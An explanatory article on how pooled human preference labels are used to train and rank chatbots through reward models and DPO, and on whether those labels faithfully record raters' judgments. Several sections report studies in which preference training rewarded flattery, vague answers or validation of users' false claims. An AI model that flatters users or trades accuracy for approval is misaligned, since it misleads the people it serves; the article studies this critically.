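# Faithfulness of Pooled Human Preference Data in Training and Evaluating AI Systems

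## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and what it means for feedback data to be faithful

Human preference data consist of people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers of AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots, use these data to train systems to produce the kind of output people favor and to rank finished systems on leaderboards. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It is useful because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can compare two answers and pick one.

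Each comparison records one person's judgment about one pair. A trained system or a leaderboard depends on many such judgments, pooled across many people. Faithfulness is how well the pooled result represents those judgments.

### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen on an empty stomach. The developer has the model write two outputs. Output A answers the question correctly in two sentences, and output B gives a page of general advice on pain relief. A rater, who may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user, makes a pairwise comparison by reading both and picking A.

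Many interfaces let the rater say how much better one output is than the other. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales with five or eight steps between the two outputs, though in early work the AI company Anthropic still converted eight-step answers into a binary signal for training. The dataset then stores the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output as a triplet. This stored answer, called the label, usually doesn't include the rater's reasons or doubts.

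Next the developer trains a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number, and training adjusts it to score the chosen output above the rejected one. In the last step the chatbot generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters don't need to look at these new outputs because the reward model scores them instead.

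The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score *r* and makes the chance that A wins depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each should win 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scale has no zero point, and a score only measures how an output compares with others, not whether it is good.

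The developer fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model that makes the observed labels as probable as possible. The quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_{(x,\, y_c,\, y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen output and *y_r* the rejected one. If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the sum for that pair is 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d), with d the score gap. It peaks where σ(d) = 0.73, at d = log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. For a single pair with plenty of labels, then, the fitted gap is just the preference share (the fraction of people who prefer A) in different units.

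Real datasets rarely have many labels per pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) noted that the vast majority of datasets at the time either used a single rater or released only aggregated answers. A reward model trained on one label per pair can estimate preference shares only by generalizing across similar prompts and outputs, and outsiders cannot directly check the estimate against the released data.

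Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the stored triplets, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that it uses "literally the same data" as a reward model. Its loss function also comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces *r* with the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training. Bad labels are therefore as much a problem for DPO as for a reward model.

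### Where faithfulness can fail

Faithfulness is a property of three links: from a person's judgment to the label, from the labels to the judgments of a population, and from the pooled data to the learned score. Any one of them can break while the others hold. (All three presuppose a target judgment, such as a snap choice or a considered view, and somebody has to decide which it is.)

A label doesn't represent the person who gave it if it reflects no stable opinion of theirs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated items in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers. One person had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Probably none of those scores measures a view about greetings. People are also inconsistent when they choose between two answers.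 In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when they had called it slightly better.

Labels can also record each rater's judgment accurately and still misrepresent the people whose judgments the developer wants. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined 1,600 machine-written news summaries scored by a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. The panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072 depending on the quality being rated, so a developer could have learned almost nothing about the experts' judgments from the crowdworkers' scores.

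Faithfulness can also be lost when preference data is turned into scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference models favored a vague one that listed broad headings.

Some of the loss at this step comes from the Bradley-Terry formula itself, because it requires a single set of scores to account for the shares for every pair. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If people in fact choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three shares. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the maximum-likelihood fit predicts 61%, 61% and 72%. Each prediction is off by about 12 percentage points, and more labels of the same kind would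 not reduce the error.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that an ideal fit with unlimited data recovers the true shares if some set of scores reproduces them and the reward model is flexible enough to express those scores. Otherwise, the fit produces the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Two developers could therefore poll the same people about the same outputs and get different scores because they paired the outputs differently. The ranking can also be wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs a case in which the majority is right on every pair but the fitted scores rank the second-best output first. When raters want different things, the fit tends to order outputs as a Borda count would, by how often each wins against the others.

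### Agreement, noise, accuracy and representativeness

Developers often check preference data in ways that sound like tests of faithfulness and measure something else. The commonest check is agreement between raters.

Imagine five raters who judge ten pairs with the instruction to pick the more helpful answer. In every pair one answer is short and correct, and the other is long, with a serious mistake in its last paragraph. Each of the five, having read both answers to the end, would pick the short one. But all five are in a hurry, skim, and pick the long one every time. The dataset now holds 50 labels and every pair is unanimous, so any statistic of agreement will look excellent. If the target is the raters' considered judgment, none of the 50 labels is faithful. (If the target is their first impression, all 50 are.)

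*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses measurement theory to distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Agreement between raters is evidence only of reliability, since raters may share a misreading of the concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The paper draws on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the managers among them tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, even though several acknowledged that it does not imply correctness.

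The expert and crowdworker panels in Narayanan's data show that two sets of labels can each be internally consistent yet almost unrelated to each other. On coherence, the reliability of the averaged scores was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so either panel would pass a routine quality check. The crowdworkers were evidently measuring something, because each one's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, whereas the experts' scores did separate the systems. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The two panels also followed different procedures (the experts had a second round in which they saw one another's scores), so expertise may not explain the difference. These are ratings of single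 summaries rather than pairwise comparisons, but the argument does not depend on that.

Annotators can disagree even when their labels are faithful, because they may want different things from an answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzed a dataset of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and traced much of the disagreement to stable differences between individual annotators rather than random variation around a shared answer. This was a single case study of one task, so the proportions may differ for chatbot comparisons.

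Random noise is a separate and in some respects milder problem. Suppose everyone prefers A, but each rater hits the wrong button 20% of the time. The recorded share is 80% where it should be 100%, and the fitted gap comes out at about 1.4 when it should be enormous. The estimated strength of the preference is badly wrong, but its direction is right, and more labels make the direction more certain. Errors that lean one way do not average out like this. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Data with no noise can still be unfaithful. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the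 developer meant "useful to this person now", will pass any test of consistency.

A label's accuracy against a known answer is separate from its faithfulness to the rater's preference. A rater who sincerely prefers a confident falsehood to a hedged truth produces a faithful but inaccurate label, while one who means to choose the falsehood but presses the wrong button produces an accurate but unfaithful one. Many comparisons have no correct answer to check against, and even where one exists, the label records only which output was judged better. Both may be wrong, as Lambert notes. This makes it hard to diagnose a bad label afterward. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) had four people re-examine pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and it shows cases in which the original label rejected a factually accurate answer in favor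 of a verbose or misleading one. The study calls these labels mistakes. They may be, but such a label could also record exactly what the original rater thought, and the study itself acknowledges that people differ over what is helpful.

Demographic representativeness affects only the link between labels and a population. A sample can match the census in age, sex, income and region even if every rater skims the responses. Three cardiologists don't represent any country's population, but their labels may be just what a developer needs if the target is the judgment of cardiologists. Who the raters are matters a good deal when the target is public opinion. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and it remains an open question how well their answers transfer to ordinary users. But a more representative sample does not correct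 careless or invented answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or nothing.

### What the usual pipeline assumes

Developers who train on pooled labels in the ordinary way make several assumptions. Two are that human preferences exist and that they can all be quantified and measured, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced through economics and philosophy in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Ghafouri and colleagues put the assumptions in terms closer to the engineering, namely that each person has a preference about the outputs, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

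Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions hold reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have settled views about it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. These conditions are probably met when raters compare a plainly good answer with a plainly bad one. The assumptions look weakest for questions of value, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or harmful, where many people have no view until asked. Researchers have mostly argued about pooling, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that the other two assumptions come first, because no method of combining answers can recover preferences that the answers never reflected.

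They are right about the logical order, but the assumption about pooling can fail even when every label is perfect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater in a pool. If 60% of the labels on a pair favor A, with one label from each rater, it could be that everyone leans slightly toward A and would choose it six times in ten, or that 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. The labels look the same in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry fit returns the same gap of about 0.4, although nobody in the second population has such a mild preference.

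## Which human judgments the data should be faithful to

One person can hold several conflicting judgments about the same two answers, so the right label depends on which of them is the target.

Maria is planning a café and asks a chatbot to check her spreadsheet. The spreadsheet shows a profit of $1,000 a month in the first year, but only because she counted a $36,000 bank loan as income, spread over twelve months. Output A congratulates her and confirms the profit. Output B tells her bluntly that a loan isn't income and that the café would lose $2,000 a month.

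### Four judgments about one pair

On Monday evening Maria glances at both outputs, finds A's gushing tone irritating and picks B. That is her choice in the moment. But Monday was unusual. On ten other evenings she would pick A eight times, because she generally likes encouragement and has never noticed the problem with the loan. If the target is the preference she holds stably over time, the label should be A. (Some people may have no stable preference about such a pair at all.)

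Given an hour and an accountant's explanation, Maria would see the mistake and pick B. The label should therefore be B if the target is the judgment she would reach with more time and information. Monday's label matches that judgment only by accident, because she was reacting to the tone. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, enough self-control and a richer set of options. With more options, Maria might well prefer an output that is both correct and kind to either A or B, but a comparison of A with B cannot record that preference.

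The developer could instead ask raters whether an output meets a stated standard, regardless of their personal preference. The same careful rater would choose B when asked which output is more accurate and A when asked which is more encouraging. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. They point out that RLHF labels typically record such judgments, because developers ask raters which output is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy. But a standard as vague as "helpful" lets raters fall back on their own taste.

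There is experimental evidence that momentary and informed judgments differ. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop with a chatbot's help for products whose features they could not see, under a requirement such as 8K resolution. Those who used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated their satisfaction at 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding. Once buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the item, was 64%. A second chatbot, trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes, scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after, with 23% regret. On immediate ratings alone the two chatbots look equally good. The size of the gap may not carry over to other uses, since few conversations have an outcome as clear as whether a television has the right resolution. (The feedback used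 for training also came from a language model standing in for people.)

People's reactions can also differ from the standards they say they hold. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people asked what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain then gave one model different sets of instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on factual questions when a simulated user pushed back, against 59.6% for the default version. Yet people who discussed policy with it, or got its feedback on their emails, rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the default version or either of two flattering ones. Participants may have disliked the tone. The ratings don't show that they prefer false answers, because the factual questions were a separate test, the policy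 topics were matters of opinion, and the final emails were about equally good with every version. Maria's label has the same ambiguity, because B is both the blunt answer and the correct one.

### The inversion problem

Even if the developer chooses Maria's considered judgment as the target, the dataset still contains only her choices. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) is named for the task of inferring an unobserved mental state from observed behavior. Its main example is a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to manage it by buying small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat whatever Doritos are there, orders large bags, and leaves the owner worse off.

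Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Maria may pick A because she values praise, because she values accuracy but missed the mistake, or because she skimmed. All three explanations predict that she will pick A again, so a model can become very good at predicting her choices without learning which explanation is correct.

The difficulty also shows up in the mathematics. A common generalization of the Bradley-Terry model adds a factor β for how reliably a person chooses what they value, where *U* is the value they place on each output:

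$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))\big)$$

Maria picks A 80% of the time, so β(*U*(A) − *U*(B)) must be about 1.4. That fits a value gap of 1.4 with β = 1, or a gap of 0.14 with β = 10. It also fits a gap of −1.4 with β = −1, meaning she values B more but systematically chooses against her own values. This last reading is perverse, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias toward simpler explanations cannot rule it out. Ordinary reward modeling in effect sets β to 1 for everyone, an assumption about raters that the labels don't establish.

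Expert labels have the same problem. A system trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what a radiologist will write, which their expertise does not always support. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, applies the point to RLHF. Raters get tired, their answers depend on their mood and the examples they have just seen, and some may answer strategically. Comparing two outputs is usually more deliberate than clicking on a post, so the problem is probably milder in RLHF than on social media.

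One remedy is to model the errors explicitly. The method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from their actions, although a handful of actions often fits several sets of preferences. Another remedy, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, is to collect a small amount of expensive, deliberate data and learn how it relates to the cheap kind. A chatbot developer could have people re-judge a few hundred pairs of responses using fact-checks, find where the quick labels go wrong, and correct the rest accordingly.

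This works only if the slow judgments are closer to the target than the quick ones. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and admit that nobody can measure these exactly. They also note that automatic responses sometimes beat deliberate ones in familiar situations. A developer can use psychology to help estimate people's considered judgments, but not to settle whether those are the ones to use.

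### Are preferences the right aim?

These remedies all try to recover a preference, perhaps a corrected one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim. They criticize the assumptions that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

Their central objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty or kindness, and a bare ordering of two options leaves those reasons out. Maria prefers A because she wants encouragement and has a false belief about loans. A developer who knows only that she chose A can't tell what she would want when she asks about a tax bill.

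Some options may also be incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. Numerical scores cannot represent this, because equal scores mean an exact tie, which the slightest improvement to either option would break.

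Preferences also change and adapt to circumstances. People who have only used flattering assistants might come to like flattery, and it's unclear why a developer should then aim to satisfy that preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, because they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

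Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have stakeholders negotiate standards suited to each system's role, then align the system with those standards. For a general chatbot, the standard is that of a good assistant, who would presumably tell Maria about the loan. Labels then serve as evidence of what the standard requires.

Those who want to keep preferences as the aim can target informed preferences, which resolves the loan example. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution but argue that it fails when values themselves change. If Maria comes to care more about independence than income, neither her old preference nor her new one is better informed. Rejecting preferences as the aim also does not require giving up reward models. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a reward function can encode revealed preferences, informed preferences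 or other targets, depending on how developers learn it, though it may not be the best way to encode norms.

Defenders can also point out that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a single score is reasonable in narrow contexts where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or solving math homework. Many requests to chatbots are probably like this. Somebody also still has to find out what the standards should be. Where people haven't agreed on standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people would hypothetically agree on, but inferring those norms is an inversion problem too.

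The critique seems right about the aim, and accepting it would mostly not change how comparisons are collected. But it would change which labels count as bad. If the standard is accuracy, a label favoring A is a mistake even when it records Maria's taste perfectly.

### Whose judgments count

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) asks which people judge the outputs, by what criteria, how developers combine the judgments, and how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences. In practice, developers have largely settled the first question by hiring raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

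Conitzer and colleagues start instead from everyone a system will affect. Developers can rarely ask all of these people, so they could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do. They could also let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals might need others to speak for them.

In Maria's case, the possible judges know different things. A paid worker has no stake in the café and perhaps two minutes to read. Maria knows how much bluntness she can take, but she badly wants good news. An accountant would notice the loan at once but has no special insight into tone. If her brother has guaranteed the loan, he could lose money because of a conversation he will never see. It would make sense to ask the accountant about accuracy, Maria about tone, and people like her brother about harm to third parties. Asking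 a single group only which output is better gives up that division of labor.

Existing datasets suggest that the choice of people and instructions matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred output validated the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it validated the user less. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public site vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values with annotators from five countries. Across all claims, the differences were smaller, at +8.6 and +1.5 points respectively. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the people and instructions may not account for the whole contrast.

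Even a representative group may be the wrong one to ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their equally weighted judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people a harm would affect most or, when disagreement is serious, even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They argue that this is fairer and that affected people tend to know more about the harm, and the second claim is easier to test. But giving all the weight to the strongest objection would let one unusual rater block a harmless answer, and somebody must still decide who counts as affected. Lambert and colleagues say the organization that builds the application should be able to explain whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

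### Writing the standard down

A developer can also write principles and have an AI system judge outputs against them. The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a language model critiques and revises its own answers in light of a list of principles written by people, called a constitution, and the developer trains on the revisions. A model also compares pairs of outputs, so no person has to. It reads a prompt, some of the principles and two outputs, and the developer uses its probability of choosing each output to train a reward model.

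Writing the list of principles still requires human judgment. Anthropic's researchers said they put their first constitution together in a "fairly ad-hoc way", and Conitzer and colleagues note that somebody must still decide who has input on it. Principles can also conflict. If "support the user" favors one output and "do not endorse false claims" favors another, someone has to rank the principles or leave the ranking to the model.

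The model must also interpret the words. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an AI judge to reward flattery and selected 20, including supportiveness and empathy. The judge turned each value into grading criteria, and the researchers trained a small model on criteria that either emphasized or suppressed the value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasized the value than when they suppressed it. The effect is small, and the researchers had selected values that might produce it. Values picked at random moved the result in both directions. Still, a principle that sounds harmless can favor output A.

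Checking the AI judge still requires human labels. To validate the grader used for these measurements, three of the paper's authors labeled 299 prompts and responses, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. That is good agreement, but with three particular people, whose judgments raise all the questions above. The main advantage of written principles is probably that people can read and argue about them, which is hard to do with a million labels.

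### Faithful data can still be wrong

Baseball umpires call strikes in a zone that is shorter and wider than the one in the rule book. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that an automated umpire trained on umpires' calls would learn the umpires' zone. Its training data would be faithful to the umpires' judgments, even though some of those judgments are wrong under the rules.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a more serious example from medicine, describing research which shows that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A system trained to predict clinicians' judgments learns the same failure. Neither more labels nor a better pooling method would help, because the judgments themselves are at fault. More time to think might not help either, since a prejudiced person may just use it to find better arguments for the prejudice.

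Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes facts from values. People's choices and beliefs are facts about them, and people can be mistaken, so a system can't become ethical just by learning from their choices. Faithfulness to human judgments is therefore not a sufficient objective.

Developers still have reason not to overrule raters whenever they disagree with them, because developers have prejudices too, and a quiet correction to a dataset is harder for outsiders to spot than a published principle. Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. This requires an accurate record of what those people think. Suppose 30% of labels favor output A. If the labels are faithful to what raters believe about accuracy, the developer knows that many raters are missing the error and can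 bring in an accountant. If the labels may be careless clicks, the developer doesn't know whether the raters disagree.

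## Whether raters hold the judgment their answer records

A label can fail to record a judgment even when the rater did not click carelessly. A rater can read two outputs with care and pick one, yet have had no view about them until asked to choose. The dataset stores that answer in the same form as a firm conviction.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers noticed long before AI developers did that people sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions on separate occasions. On several issues the earlier answers hardly predicted the later ones. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion to report and had answered more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking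 ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered.

The psychologist Paul Slovic made a milder claim in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often care about things that bear on a choice but have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they build one on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The classic evidence is an experiment with gambles that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. Many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small win to a bet with a small chance of a large one, but when asked to price each bet, many of the same people priced the second one higher. This preference reversal is hard to explain if people are looking up an existing ranking. The answers still show that people care about both the odds and the prize, but not which of the two a person will weigh more heavily next week.

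In other cases people hold a firm judgment but read the question differently. Psychometricians call a question measurement invariant if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. In 2000, Vandenberg and Lance reviewed the methods for testing this. Suppose three raters must pick the more helpful reply to someone who has just lost a job. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean comforting, and the third wants a list of things to do. Their labels will look like evidence of different tastes, although the three might agree completely if somebody told them which kind of help to judge.

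### How often ratings conflict

Ghafouri and colleagues use these ideas to sort responses into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values. A constructed preference carries some, but the response depends on which considerations were on the rater's mind. A measurement artifact occurs when the task fails, for example because a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer being rated. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may be loosely formed.

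The boundary between having a preference and lacking one is blurry. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who would pick A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. They worry that the same 75% could come from a rater who has no preference, or from one who reacts to wording that the model shouldn't learn from.

To estimate how common conflicting answers are, they needed people who had judged nearly the same thing more than once. Few feedback datasets include such people, but they found two that do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number. In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), US-based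 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts, rather than answers, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted two prompts as a match at 0.9 or above in PRISM, but lowered the cutoff to 0.7 in PluriHarms because nobody there had rated the same prompt twice. They called a matched pair inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

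Both percentages are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its eighth-graders. About half the raters scored the second more than 15 points higher, as the paper says they should, but those answers still count toward the 35.7%. By the paper's breakdown, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations differ in the expected direction.

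The other three pairs are a fairer test because they make the same request in different words. In these pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average score on that pair also fell, from 80 to 65, so the rewording made the request look milder to raters in general, though some may not have understood the technical terms. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, because the changes went in both directions and canceled out.

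Many of the matched pairs in PRISM contain different answers, which is a problem because raters were asked to give different answers different scores. When Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed down the 136 inconsistent pairs, they dropped 70 because the prompt was the same but the chatbot's answer was not. In a robustness check at the same cutoff, they also counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 55% were inconsistent. They don't explain why this is so far from 19.9%.

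### The 44 repeated items

The best evidence is the 44 cases that remained after the narrowing. In each, one person rated the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once, and the scores were 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

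Their leading example of a non-attitude is the "Hello" exchange that one person scored at 10, 50 and 100. Their example of a constructed preference is one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A rater could fairly see that answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another. Their measurement artifacts include the scores of 1 and 47 that one person gave a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's question. That person presumably didn't read the reply properly one of the two times.

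Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content. They put all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, in the non-attitude category and treat this pattern as support for their scheme, but it follows almost directly from the way they classified the cases. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe the raters' states of mind. They also selected only cases with conflicting scores, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

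The cases also fit the paper's larger argument badly, because that argument is mainly about questions of value and only four of the 44 items were about values. Ghafouri and colleagues classified none of those four as non-attitudes. The clear examples of missing opinions are about greetings and simple facts.

The slider may also explain some of the conflicts. PRISM shows up to four answers to an opening message at once, so a person may score each one relative to the others. A stock greeting might get 100 beside three clumsy ones and 10 beside three charming ones, even if the person would always rank all seven in the same order. Pairwise comparisons would record that stable ranking. Kirk and colleagues themselves say the slider adds noise within each person's scores because scoring is more demanding than picking a favorite.

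Some of the repeats may not be separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM shows two answers sampled from one model, and these will sometimes be identical. One of the 44 items is a reply to a user's thanks for investing advice, and the user scored that reply at both 100 and 50. The reply seems too specific to have appeared in two conversations, so the user probably saw two copies of it on one screen. Four of the nine PRISM examples the paper describes include a score of exactly 50, which is odd for a slider without numbers, and perhaps those raters never moved it.

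A large gap between two scores can therefore come from the interface, and the paper gives no reliable way to tell this apart from a missing opinion, though this doesn't show that raters do have opinions about greetings. Inattention could also cause the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts persist among raters who pass attention checks, but those checks exclude only the least attentive raters, and someone who passes can still lapse on one item in fifty. They also find that removing inconsistent raters changes some majority verdicts, but this would be true whatever caused the inconsistency.

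One of the same datasets also provides evidence to the contrary. *PluriHarms* reports that models tailored to individual raters predicted harm scores significantly better than models built on the consensus. That would be impossible if the scores were mostly random, because the models would have nothing stable to learn about each rater.

### Swapped choices that raters don't notice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested more directly whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice. The design comes from a 2005 experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces, then were shown the face they had rejected and asked to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

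Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them choose the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. On half of the trials, Wu then showed them a single answer on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four of these times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants failed to detect 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people detected none.

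One person had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly states that Lucifer is a planet. In their explanation, the person praised that answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Failing to notice a swap does not show that these people had no real preference. A rater might pick the shorter of two recipes because it uses fewer pans. The next page shows the longer recipe alone, and it looks fine as well. After a dozen similar pairs, the rater may not remember which recipe was which, so they write that it is clear and easy to follow. They had a reason for their choice but have forgotten it, and they might well pick the short recipe if they saw both again.

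Wu's analysis of the explanations supports this reading in many cases. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the explanation described the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the substituted answer, and another 35.5% were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). In the remaining 9% of trials, the person detected the swap. So people retained something of their original choice in at least 43.5% of the swapped trials. AI models did most of this coding, with manual checks, and deciding which answer an explanation draws on takes some interpretation.

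The 91% figure also depends on a strict definition of detection. A swap counted as detected only if the person wrote that the answer shown wasn't the one they had selected, so someone who only criticized the answer counted as fooled. Nine people who flagged nothing during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. They may have noticed and kept quiet, as many paid workers would if a website appeared to have a bug.

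Wu argues that it makes no difference whether raters silently noticed the swap, because annotation platforms record only the label. But on a real platform nobody swaps the answers, and the label records the click the rater made before any explanation. The experiment did not test whether raters would click the same answer a second time, and Wu leaves this to future work.

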